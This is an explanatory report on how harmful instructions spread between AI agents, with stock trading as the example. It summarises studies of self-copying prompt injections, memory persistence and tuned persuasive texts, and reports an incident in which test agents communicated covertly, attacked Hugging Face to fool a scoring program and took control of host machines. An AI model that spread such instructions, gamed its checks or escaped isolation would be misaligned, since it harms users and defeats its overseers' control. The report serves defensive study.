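# How a malicious AI agent spreads through a network of agents, with trading networks as the example

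## How one bad agent can affect many

An AI agent is a program that takes actions as well as producing text. Most agents today combine a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with ordinary software that lets it send messages, query databases, run code or place orders. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a loop in which it plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. This loop distinguishes an agent from a chatbot that answers one question and stops, and it means that an agent's mistake can take effect before anyone has looked at it.

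A network of agents is a group in which one agent's output becomes another's input. A company may set up such a network on purpose, with one agent that reads insurance claims and another that pays them. Networks also form without a plan, when strangers' agents post to the same website or trade in the same market. Reid and colleagues point out that when agents interact across organisations, failures can arise from the interaction itself, which is outside any one organisation's controls.

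An agent in such a network can go bad by becoming malicious or by being faulty. A malicious agent pursues a harmful aim, either because its builder gave it that aim or because an outsider took it over. Outsiders often do this through prompt injection, in which they plant instructions in a web page, an email or a news item, and the agent follows them as though its owner had written them. A faulty agent does harm by mistake. LLMs are prone to such mistakes because they fabricate answers and lose track of long tasks. A faulty trading agent might sell 4,000 shares when its owner meant 400. The difference matters for defence because an attacker, unlike a bug, adapts to obstacles. It matters much less for the rest of the network, because a sell order for 4,000 shares has the same effect on the price whether it was placed maliciously or by mistake.

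### A small trading network

The simplest trading network consists of agents that decide what to buy and sell, brokers that hold their accounts and pass on their orders, an exchange that matches buyers with sellers and publishes the price of each trade, and news feeds that supply headlines and company reports. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes how a single agent turns data into an order. Software gathers prices and text and adds a record of earlier trades, the model reasons about this information to reach a decision, and an execution component turns the decision into an order. The result of the trade then feeds into the next decision. What looks like one agent may itself be a small network. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes recent designs in which analyst, researcher, manager and trader agents process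 market data together before they trade.

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a number of shares, either at whatever price is available (a market order) or only at a stated price or better (a limit order). Unfilled limit orders wait at the exchange in a list called the order book. Suppose the buyers waiting for one company's stock want 100 shares at $50.00, 200 at $49.90 and 300 at $49.70. An agent sends a market order to sell 400 shares. The exchange fills 100 at $50.00, 200 at $49.90 and the last 100 at $49.70, and the published price drops by 30 cents. Price impact is how far the price moves per share traded, which here is 30 cents over 400 shares, or 0.075 cents a share. If buyers had been waiting for 10,000 shares at $50.00, the same order would not have moved the price. A bad order therefore does far more damage in a thinly traded stock, or when buyers have withdrawn.

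The company hasn't changed, so its fundamental value (what the share is worth apart from its current market price) is the same as before. But traders can't look that value up, so they estimate it from the profits they expect the company to make, and a falling price is a hint that somebody may have learned something bad.

Another agent's owner has told it to sell if the price falls below $49.80. Customers can already give agents standing instructions like this. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes the "Loop", a feature at the American brokerage Robinhood that lets a customer have an agent check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold. The agent with the $49.80 rule sells. The published price connects it to the agent that sold the 400 shares, though the two have never exchanged a message and may run at different brokers on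 different models. The sale would still go through if an engineer closed every message channel between them, so a map of which agents communicate with each other would miss this link.

### Four routes from one agent to others

The most literal way for a bad agent to affect others is to get them to copy its instructions. An infected agent writes a message containing harmful instructions, and the agent that reads it follows them and includes them in its own messages. An agent is infected when it adopts harmful instructions from another source and passes them on, and each transfer from one agent to the next is called a hop. Copying requires a channel for text, such as a shared inbox, a document store or the exchange between an analyst agent and a trader agent. An agent that follows a planted instruction but passes nothing on is a victim of the attack but is not infected, and the chain ends with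 it.

Agents may also imitate another agent without communicating with it. An agent instructed to copy a successful account will also copy its mistakes. Economists call this herding, which means following what others do instead of using one's own information. Herding can be rational, as in an information cascade, where each newcomer ignores its own signal because of the choices others have already made. Roberts raises the possibility that trading agents will confer and move en masse into or out of an asset. Imitation could cause the same rush even if the agents never conferred.

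An agent can also react to a price that the bad agent moved, as with the $49.80 rule. The reacting agent may be working correctly and doing exactly what its owner wants. It hasn't adopted an instruction or opinion from another agent, but its sale lowers the price further for every other agent in the market.

Finally, many agents may make the same mistake because they receive the same bad input or share a model. For example, 300 agents might all sell after reading one false headline on a news feed. Agents that share a model might also misread a genuine report in the same way. Using a mixture of models does not guarantee protection. Wang and Saxena tested models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, and all three sold an entire position after a single fake headline.

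This last case is simultaneous failure and not, strictly speaking, spread, because no agent passed anything to another. If any one of the 300 agents were switched off before the headline arrived, the other 299 would still sell. When agents copy instructions from one another, by contrast, removing an early one may protect every agent downstream of it. The underlying condition for simultaneous failure is common exposure, in which many agents depend on the same model, data or news and so make correlated errors. Such dependence is fairly widespread. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of the financial firms surveyed said they used OpenAI's models.

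A single episode can combine several routes. For example, a malicious agent plants a false report, 300 agents that read it sell, the price falls, and agents that never saw the report sell because the price fell. Someone who looks only for infected agents will find only the one that planted the report, or none if a person planted it.

### The reproduction number

For copied instructions, epidemiology supplies a useful measure. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of agents that one infected agent infects. In its simplest form it is a product:

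R = contacts × chance of infection per contact

Suppose an infected agent reaches ten other agents, called its contacts, and each has a 5% chance of infection. R, the average number of agents it infects, is then 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. The first infected agent, the seed, infects half an agent on average, and the next hop adds a quarter. The average size of the whole outbreak, including the seed, is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 agents.

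When the chance of infection per contact is 20%, R is 2. The seed infects two agents, those two infect four more, and after five hops the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63. After ten hops it would be 2,047. Raising the chance fourfold turns an outbreak that died out into one that keeps growing. The threshold for growth is R = 1, or a 10% chance with ten contacts per agent.

Actual outcomes vary considerably around these averages by chance. If the contacts succeed or fail independently, a seed with a 5% chance per contact infects nobody in 60% of cases (0.95 to the tenth power), and the average reaches two only because a minority of chains run longer. Even at 20%, the seed infects nobody in 11% of cases, and about 16% of outbreaks die out by themselves. So one test run in which nothing spread is weak evidence that R is below 1.

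The formula also shows that an outbreak can happen even with a resistant model if enough agents read the same channel. Wang and Saxena calculated from published success rates for prompt injection that, with ten agents on one channel, a single compromised agent could start an outbreak even against the most resistant frontier model in the benchmark they used. By the arithmetic above, that corresponds to a chance of more than 10% per contact. They did not observe such an outbreak, however, and a successful injection only requires the agent to obey the planted instruction, while an infection also requires the agent to pass it on.

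The figure of 63 depends on three assumptions. The first is random mixing, which means that any agent is as likely to reach any other. Real agents often work in teams that mostly read one another's output, so some of an infected agent's ten contacts will already have the infection, and growth slows. A channel that everyone reads speeds growth up. The second assumption is no recovery, meaning nobody resets an infected agent before it has reached all its contacts. The third is an unlimited supply of uninfected agents, and this is the first to fail in a small network. In a network of 100 agents, the sixth hop would require 64 new infections when only 37 uninfected agents remain.

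R is a poor guide to the routes that do not involve copying. Every agent in a market sees the price, so the effect of a sell-off depends on the total amount sold rather than the number of contacts. One sale of 400 shares may not trigger any other agent's rule, but ten such sales in the same minute could move the price enough to trigger many of them. When a false headline on a shared feed makes 300 agents sell, R is still zero. Exchanges have circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading when the price crosses a set limit, regardless of who infected whom.

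### How many agents trade with real money

A research agent summarizes company filings for a person, who decides what to do with the summary, while a trading agent sends the order itself. Figures on "AI in finance" can obscure this distinction, which matters because a person who reads a bad summary has a chance to notice. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, similarly separates decision support from execution and expects most agents in the near term to be supervised assistants with limited powers to execute. A research agent can still do harm if a trading agent takes its summary as input, because no person then checks the summary before the order is sent.

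The clearest public count of accounts comes from Robinhood. In late May 2026, the company began letting customers connect their own agents to dedicated accounts, where an agent can trade a set amount of money without a human approving each order. The Information, a technology news site, reported in July 2026 that customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts. By late September, according to Roberts, more than 150,000 of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers had done so, or about one in 190.

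A Robinhood vice president told The Information that some customers appeared to use their agentic accounts mainly for research, so the number of open accounts may overstate the number of active traders. Roberts writes that agents are "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day, which would be about 200 trades per account. But TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026) describes the same figure as a count of tool queries, and finanzen.at's *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (2026) likewise says that agents use Robinhood's tools that often. A tool query can be a request for a price or for the contents of an account, so the number of trades is probably far smaller.

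The count of accounts may soon be out of date, because at the end of September Robinhood began offering all its customers a ready-made agent that takes instructions in plain English. In the demonstration Roberts describes, the customer could choose among three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, so a large number of customers would be choosing from very few models. eToro, Public and Coinbase let customers connect their own agents. Robinhood restricts each agent to its dedicated account, lets the customer cap the size of its trades and offers an optional approval step. Those limits protect the customer more than the market, because price impact adds up across accounts. If 150,000 agents each sold $1,000 of one stock on the same morning, the orders would total $150 million.

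The percentages for professional firms are higher and harder to interpret. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 52% of financial firms were at least piloting agentic AI for any purpose, including customer service and software development, with 29% at the pilot stage and 23% further along. In trading and portfolio work, 40% of fintechs and 42% of traditional firms reported at least piloting some kind of AI, not necessarily agents. Neither result gives the share of firms whose agents place orders.

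In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms for now mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and that this could change quickly. She was drawing on a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board. The academic designs are also some distance from live trading. Of the 15 that Wang and Saxena examined, seven came with released code, and none of those releases contained the part that would place an order. However, the same paper names RockAlpha and Composer as services whose agents already manage real money. None of these counts shows how much money agents control, and a single agent on a bank's trading desk could move a price further than thousands of Robinhood accounts.

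## The view that harmful instructions pass between agents like an infection

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Some security researchers see the same danger in instructions that agents copy from one another. They think an attacker has to get such instructions into the network only once, because the agents then spread them through their normal work.

Proponents of this view point out that an LLM receives its owner's instructions, web pages, emails and other agents' messages as a single stream of text, and can't reliably tell which words come from someone entitled to give it orders. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that became infected through coherent reasoning. They treated a stranger's message as a routine change to their settings and made the change. If agents are usually infected this way, training models to refuse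 openly harmful requests won't be enough, because these requests don't look harmful.

### The cycle, and why memory matters

An infection requires an agent to read harmful text during its work, save it where its later sessions will read it, and copy it into something that another agent will read.

An agent can save a harmful instruction because it keeps notes between sessions. The LLM retains nothing from one session to the next, so the surrounding software stores notes and settings in files and loads them when each session begins. Suppose someone plants an instruction in a company report to favour one stock and to repeat the instruction in future work. A research agent at an investment fund reads the report and saves the instruction among its owner's preferences. The next morning, it includes the instruction in a note on an unrelated company. A trading agent reads the note and saves the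 instruction too, and can then pass it on to other agents.

If the research agent had kept no notes, the instruction would have vanished at the end of the session. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, give a version of the reproduction number that shows how much this matters. In the simplest case it is

R = (λ / γ) × q

where λ is the number of agents that an infected agent reaches per day, γ is the daily rate at which infections end, and q is the chance that an agent it reaches adopts the harmful instructions. Since γ is a rate, 1/γ is the average length of an infection in days. Take an infected agent that reaches one other agent a day, with a 20% chance of adoption. If an infection lasts one day, R is 0.2 and the outbreak dies out. If the agent saves the instructions and its owner takes ten days to notice, R is 2. The text is no more persuasive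 than before, but the agent has ten times as many chances to pass it on.

In the experiments so far, agents have hardly ever removed harmful text from their own notes. Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 trials, and the harmful text was still in the settings file at the end of every trial. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of assistants whose users exchange documents, followed 1,473 infected agents and found that the harmful text almost never disappeared from memory over as many as 15 rounds of work.

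The idea goes back to simulations from 2024. In Agent Smith, a harmful image placed in one agent's memory spread through a simulated population as the agents met in pairs. In Lee and Tiwari's Prompt Infection, text copied itself between communicating agents in much the same way. Men and colleagues, in the "Troublemaker" study, gave each agent a separate memory and found that harmful content tended to fade as it spread, unless the attacker had designed it to be recalled and copied. Researchers built these simplified populations for their experiments, while the studies from 2026 use agent software that people run.

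### AgentWorm

Zhang and colleagues tested OpenClaw, a free program for running a personal agent on one's own computer. It had more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026, by the project's own count. They ran several unmodified copies on an isolated machine and linked them through a simulated chat channel. They infected one agent by hand and then left them all alone.

The infected agent tried to reach the next one by sharing a link to a web page, recommending an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or sending the instructions directly. The harmful task was to collect information about the host computer, waste its resources, or fetch further orders from the attacker. Running each of the nine combinations 50 times on each of five models gave 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the target saved the instructions, carried out the harmful task after a restart, and then passed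 the instructions on in reply to a routine request.

The attack succeeded in 63% of trials. Across the five models, the rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Add-ons worked best, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web links. Even Kimi-K2.5 accepted the add-on in about half of its trials.

The attack succeeded more often when it was repeated. The infected agent could make up to three attempts on each target, each lasting up to eight turns of conversation. Against DeepSeek-V3.2, the attack succeeded on the first attempt in 54% of trials and within three attempts in 78%. A safety test that sends one message and records a refusal would therefore miss much of the risk.

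The headline figure combines spread with damage, which can occur at different rates. Kimi-K2.5 passed the instructions on in 55% of trials but carried out the harmful task in only 48%, because it often blocked the command when the time came to run it. Some of its agents therefore spread the instructions without doing anything visibly wrong themselves, and an owner who watches only for damage would miss them.

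To see how far an infection could travel, Zhang and colleagues also ran 90 chains, each capped at five hops. Chains averaged 4.8 hops through add-ons, 4.1 through web links and 3.0 through direct messages. Direct-message chains were shorter because an LLM rewords a message each time it passes one on, so the instructions gradually become vaguer and less commanding, while an add-on or web page stays the same however many agents read it. Minimax-M2.5 was the study's default model, so these averages probably describe the most compliant of the five models.

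The paper's most alarming figures are projections. Zhang and colleagues assumed that each infected agent contacts five others per round, multiplied that by the measured success rates, and got an R between 2.0 and 4.2. In their model of 40,000 agents, 95% to 97% end up infected if owners clean 5% of infected agents each round, and 37% to 58% if owners clean half. The model lets any agent meet any other, and it applies a success rate from undisturbed conversations to channels where agents have other messages to handle and people may be watching. Zhang and colleagues accept that real spread would be slower. The assumed number of contacts is a weaker part of the calculation than the success rates. With five contacts, R exceeds 1 before any clean-up whenever the chance per contact is above 20%, so the measured rates could be twice too high and the outbreak would still grow.

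The problem doesn't seem to be limited to OpenClaw. An adapted version of the attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Hermes Agent, a separately written program with extra security checks. With the same model, the add-on route on OpenClaw succeeded in 91% of trials.

### Infection through shared documents

The agents in AgentWorm could talk to each other, as could those in another 2026 study, the Mind Viruses experiments. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a harder case for the attacker, in which the agents never exchange messages. Each agent is one person's assistant and has a private memory. People ask their assistants to read, write and edit documents, then pass the documents to other people. A harmful instruction spreads only if an assistant saves it while reading one document and later reproduces it while writing another, during a task unrelated to the instruction.

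The main experiment covered 36 simulated groups of 3 to 12 people, in settings that included customer support, software engineering and social gatherings. Each group started with one poisoned document and ran twice with each of four models, and every assistant in a run used the same model. The attacker's goals ranged from planting a false preference for a brand of soft drink to repeatedly running software the attacker chose. For each model, an automated search had first tuned the text that carried the attacker's instructions, using separate groups.

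The poisoned document got into at least one assistant's memory in 78% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. By the end, 38% of assistants had adopted the goal with GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% with Kimi-K2.6, 85% with GPT-OSS-120B and 98% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share that had also kept the instruction to pass it on ranged from 32% to 73%.

Clean assistants were protected more because many of the documents they read were uninfected than because they resisted infected ones. When a clean assistant read an infected document, it adopted the goal between 69% and 100% of the time. But only 18% to 55% of the documents that clean assistants read were infected, partly because infected assistants often left the harmful text out of what they wrote.

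Twelve larger runs, each with 30 assistants and three poisoned documents, allowed a direct estimate of R. The infection eventually reached 60% to 80% of assistants with GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 77% with each of the other models. Assistants infected in the first 15 rounds infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. R then fell below 1 as clean assistants ran out. The highest average, 2.1 for Kimi-K2.6, comes from 25 assistants infected early, one of which infected 19 others. Without that assistant, the average is about 1.4.

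That assistant was an extreme case of a general pattern. Across the twelve runs, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run. This unevenness affects how to interpret an average R. If nine out of ten infected agents infect nobody and the tenth infects 16, R is 1.6, but an outbreak that starts from one randomly chosen agent will stop there nine times in ten. If it does reach the tenth agent, it grows suddenly. In a trading firm, the main concern would be an agent whose morning note every trading agent reads.

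Documents acted as a second kind of memory. In one run, a single document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 rounds. Counting onward transmissions, it accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections. In another run, a line of infection stopped spreading for 23 rounds, then resumed because its documents were still in circulation. Wiping one assistant's memory doesn't end such an outbreak, since the next document it opens may reinfect it.

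Two features of the design favoured the attacker. The experimenters arranged the larger groups so that outbreaks would not die out trivially, which makes these runs better evidence of the pattern of spread than of its frequency. The attacker also ran an outside service that restored the full harmful text in each new document, so an infected assistant had to remember only a short instruction to use the service. *Share-Borne AI Virus* argues that the assistant still does the copying, because it writes the goal into its draft before it calls the service. That is true, but the service prevents the gradual fading that weakened direct messages in AgentWorm. Without the service, the attack infected 21% of assistants, reaching a second hop in 30% of runs and a third hop in 12%. That test used a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the comparison is rough.

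Finding a text that worked also took more test jobs for stronger models. The search took 4,002 jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna and 109 for the easiest model. For Grok 4.6, the experimenters stopped after 571 jobs because of the cost, when about 20% of runs were reaching a second hop. They suspect that a longer search would have succeeded, as it eventually did with Luna, but they didn't show this. They also didn't try the strongest models available.

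Outside such experiments the evidence is thinner. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts containing prompt injections aimed at AI readers that appeared within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The count covers attempts, so we can't tell from it how many agents obeyed. The paper also cites a report by OpenAI that self-copying injections emerged during adversarial training of its models, with no effect outside simulated tools. So a person may not need to design such text by hand.

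### Infection without an attacker

The experiments above all start with an attacker. Wu and colleagues, at the Chinese technology company Tencent, extend the infection view to agents that go wrong by themselves. They separate three events that a single failure rate would combine. First, an agent on a legitimate task deviates, for example by deciding to steal an answer it was supposed to work out. Other agents then see its plan and adopt it. Finally, some of the affected agents recover, because they notice the problem or because someone resets them.

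A very low rate of first deviations gives less protection than it seems to, because a large population has so many chances to produce one. If p is the chance of a deviation per decision and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one deviation in M decisions is

1 − (1 − p)^M

If p is one in 100,000, a group of agents that makes 100,000 decisions has a 63% chance of at least one deviation. At a million decisions, at least one is nearly certain. Making deviations rarer delays the first case but does not change R, which depends on how many agents the plan reaches, how readily they adopt it and how long they stay affected. A developer's agents could therefore have an excellent safety record when tested individually, and one failure could still spread through the population.

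This argument works only if agents that rarely start a harmful course of action will readily continue one. Wu and colleagues tested this in 20 scenarios, including refunds, medical privacy, software releases and the shutdown of a model. Each model faced every scenario in three forms: a normal task, a direct request for the harmful action, and a work history in which the harmful course was already under way. To produce these histories, the researchers used a model with weakened refusals and stopped it just before it acted. The tested model then received the history as its own earlier work, with only the instruction to continue. A protected log recorded whether it carried out the harmful action, so threats and failed attempts did not count.

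| Model | Harm on normal task | Harm after direct request | Harm after inherited course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The comparison between the last two columns is the most informative, because the harmful aim is the same in both. GLM-5.3 refused or failed to carry out the direct request in 16 of 20 scenarios, but it completed the harmful action in 11 of 20 when that action appeared as unfinished work. The result for Qwen3.8-27B adds little, since that model carried out nearly every direct request. The figures are coarse because each scenario was run only once. A result of 0 in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so the normal-task column doesn't establish that deviations are rare.

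A follow-up experiment raises a more serious doubt about what the result means for networks. When Wu and colleagues cut the histories short, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no harm, even with three quarters of the history in place. GLM-5.3-Flash did harm in 6 of 60 shortened runs, and in all six the cut had left a complete command in the history. The models seem to respond more to a complete action waiting to be carried out than to a harmful plan. An agent might inherit such an action when it takes over another's half-finished job, but usually not when it reads a message from a stranger, and it would also recognize the plan in that message as someone else's.

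Wu and colleagues state that they observed no self-sustaining outbreak. They tested one handover, from a prepared history to one recipient, and did not measure whether the recipient would infect other agents. They also audited public test environments and found that supposedly separate runs could sometimes exchange data, but they did not combine the two findings in a single experiment.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

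The closest thing to a natural experiment happened inside OpenAI in July 2026, when the company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated. Some of them discovered that they could leave notes for one another in a shared service that supplied software packages, and they began using it to communicate. An attack followed, which OpenAI did not connect with this activity until July 20.

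Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They mostly hoped to learn how the test's scoring program worked so they could fool it.

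One agent's harmful plan appears to have spread to hundreds of others, which would make this a real-world case of infection. But the 700 agents might also have done the same thing because they were similar, or because each arrived at the plan independently.

The agents had a lot in common. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so the agents that gathered there overwhelmingly had a reason to cheat. The agents also shared training. OpenAI found that the internal model behind most of the activity had sometimes learned during training to communicate through improvised channels, and that training had rewarded this. Many agents were looking for a way to cheat before they found the board, so the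 incident didn't grow from one rare deviation.

Agents also discovered some things independently. Another, less important board had appeared about five hours before the main one. According to OpenAI, two agents gained full control of the machines that hosted their test environments on July 9, the second without help from the first.

The timing of the attack is harder to explain without communication. Early on July 11, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to take part. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began joined it quickly. These agents had the same tasks and training as the day before, but the posted method was new. Agents had also started in separate batches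 over several days, so they should have reached Hugging Face at more scattered times if each had been acting independently. Agents that first found the board during the attack joined in soon after arriving.

Wijk and colleagues also read the agents' written reasoning and found that agents recognised the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were inclined to help their peers. OpenAI lists messages between agents as one cause of the incident, along with impossible tasks and the models' persistence over long periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that came from a single coordinating agent, sometimes through other agents.

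So communication very probably did spread the attack, but it mainly spread a method to agents that already wanted what the method would get them. This finding is too narrow to establish the infection view. The 90% figure describes only agents that had already chosen to take part in an unauthorised board, a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. One post on a shared board can also reach everyone at once, so the number of participants can't be used to calculate an R or count hops. The agents were also running without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. When OpenAI later measured how often a model attacks infrastructure in this test, it found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's settings and instructions.

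A cleaner test would be to rerun the same agents on the same tasks with the post about the working method removed from the board. If most of them then left Hugging Face alone, the post was the cause. If hundreds still found a way in, their shared tasks and training would have been enough to cause the behavior without the post.

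## The view that infection is real but limited

Some researchers accept that agents can infect one another but think most attempts will fail against current models. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the Swiss university EPFL, make the most detailed case for this view in *Mind Viruses*. They define a "mind virus" as an idea or goal that leads agents that adopt it to spread it. They consider the threat real but currently limited.

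Their experiments mainly tested whether an infected agent could infect another by persuading it through ordinary messages, without getting it to install an add-on or read a poisoned document. To find persuasive texts, the researchers had an LLM write variations and kept the ones that spread best.

### Six agents on a coding project

In the first experiment, five agents worked on a list of programming tasks in a shared workspace, where they could also message one another. A sixth agent had one of four ideas in its standing instructions and could only send messages. Each agent had 30 turns. Two of the ideas were benign (concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems), and two were harmful (AI dominance over humans and world dominance by one country).

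At the end, the researchers told each of the five agents that its conversation was about to be erased and gave it one last turn to write in its memory file. Another LLM scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. This strictly tests whether an agent took up the idea, but it can miss agents that only pass it on. An agent that retold a story about whales and urged others to repeat it scored only 1, though it could still have infected a teammate.

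Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B adopted the aim of AI dominance, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. The two benign ideas spread more widely, and Haiku 4.5 adopted both. One would expect this pattern if training a model to refuse harmful requests from people also makes it refuse them from other agents. DeepSeek V3.2 showed no infection with the AI welfare idea, but only because it never wrote the idea down, which the researchers attribute mostly to a lack of ability.

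Infected Gemini agents dropped their assigned work. They often altered startup files so the idea would persist, and they talked about converting or shutting out teammates who hadn't joined. More serious actions were rare. In one of 20 trials, an agent sent a command to the cloud service that hosted its machine.

The researchers also tried a layout in which the infected agent could message only one teammate, who could message the rest. Adoption was low, because the idea usually failed to get past that teammate. A trading firm may well have this layout, with a research agent that reads outside material and a trading agent that receives messages only from the research agent. However, the search had scored its texts in the open layout, where the first agent could message everyone directly, so texts that could spread through an intermediary had little advantage in the scoring.

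### A chain of agents that forget

The second experiment did favour such texts. Two agents on separate, isolated computers could exchange messages for ten turns each. The infected agent then lost its conversation history and met new agents with only its files. One of those files held its standing instructions and loaded automatically at the start of every session, as in OpenClaw. An LLM judge read the files that each new agent had changed and decided whether they would lead that agent to spread the message in its next session.

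Besides ideologies, the researchers tested four actions: leaving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, secretly labelling a user's code, deleting files from the user's home directory, and running an installation script from an unknown source. They found texts that spread all four on both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Haiku never spread an openly harmful ideology, but it spread an instruction to delete files when the text presented this as useful housekeeping. Several attempts to make it spread an instruction to steal secrets failed. These models seem to resist what looks harmful to them, but they can still spread harmful instructions that look like routine work.

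Agents that stored the message in their standing instructions infected the next agent in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that saved it in another file. Most of the second group's failures came from agents that woke up and never mentioned the message. About 88% of infected agents used the standing instructions, so the average infection rate across both groups is about 50%. At that rate, the infection would grow once each agent met more than two others.

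The case that infection is limited rests on how much the infection rate fell when the researchers changed the model or the circumstances. Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put the message in its standing instructions, the model deleted the message and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its standing instructions were blank. But GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer. Anthropic makes the Claude models, which is a reason for outside researchers to replicate the Sonnet result. The team has published its code.

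Agents with work to do also spread the message less, mostly because infected agents got absorbed in their tasks and forgot about it. Trading agents usually have work to do, but this protection might not hold if the instruction is hidden in the work itself, such as in a company report that the agent has to read.

### Why a message can outlive its aim

Some of the ideologies changed as they passed along the chain, while the rate of infection stayed about the same. A message about AI rights became a promise among agents to treat one another as real, and a message in favour of American dominance became a note about how much agents depend on the Linux operating system. The researchers could see this because they measured infection and ideology separately. They counted an agent as infected if its files were likely to make it pass something on, whatever the content, and then tested for the original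 ideology with questions designed to bring it out.

The paper attributes the drift to two causes. Agents tended not to overwrite their existing instructions, so the message blended with ordinary advice about being helpful. Agents also reworded the message, usually into a form that other agents were more likely to accept.

The message keeps spreading even when its original aim is lost, because the next infection requires only the instruction to pass the message on. If each retelling has a 90% chance of preserving the aim, about 35% of the infected agents still have it after ten hops (0.9 to the tenth power). All the infected agents still have the instruction to pass the message on, because any agent that lost it infected nobody. Losing a harmful aim may even help the message spread, since the next agent has less to object to.

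After ten hops, a planted instruction to favour one stock could therefore survive only as a habit of forwarding a certain note. Counting the agents that forward the note would then overstate the harm. But when agents copied the text word for word instead of retelling it, some ideologies stayed mostly intact for ten hops.

### A short warning

The most encouraging result was that the four actions stopped spreading when one paragraph was added to an agent's standing instructions. The paragraph said that some agents carry ideas that spread themselves, and that the agent should not comply with a request it is also supposed to pass on. Some warned agents even persuaded the infected agent to clean its own files.

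Papadopoulos and colleagues then repeated their search against warned agents running Haiku 4.5. In 15 generations and more than 150 texts, they found none that got past the first hop, and the only one they report as getting that far did so about 5% of the time. The warning probably works so well because it describes the one thing a message needs in order to spread, which is a clear request to be passed on. An attacker can disguise the harmful action, but agents soon stop passing on a message that lacks this request. The researchers didn't rule out that a text could get an agent to ignore the warning altogether.

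Warnings did much less against AgentWorm, the attack on OpenClaw agents. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the best warning reduced the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%. If each infected agent contacts five others, as Zhang and colleagues assumed, a 37% success rate gives an R of about 1.9 and the outbreak grows, while a 5% rate gives an R of 0.25 and it dies out. The wording of the warnings may explain part of the difference, since Zhang and colleagues took theirs from what OpenClaw users already write. The way the attack spreads may explain more of it, because a recommended add-on looks less like a chain letter than a message does.

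A warning could also do harm in a firm whose agents have good reasons to pass instructions on, because a trading agent that treats every forwarded request as suspect might ignore a genuine instruction to stop.

### Tests in larger networks

*Mind Viruses* tested whether its messages could spread through public posts, using a local imitation of Moltbook, the social network for agents. Each new agent read a feed with an infected post at the top, and the team checked whether it later wrote a post that infected another agent. Long searches on Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash found no text that infected a second agent this way. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and their own posts mixed the message with whatever else they had been reading. Only a hybrid attack did better, in which a conventional script rewrote the agent's files so that the agent didn't have to copy anything.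 This infection passed to the next agent about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and 5% on GPT-5.4.

The team also searched the real Moltbook for outbreaks, using posts up to March 18, 2026. After removing one spam campaign, they had about 700,000 posts. They identified roughly 2,000 of these, by about 400 authors, as attempts to spread something. In the clearest case, seven automated accounts wrote most of the posts. A few other agents joined in, but they stopped soon after the seven did. One campaign, for a mock religion, continued briefly after its main promoter stopped, though human interest may have kept it going.

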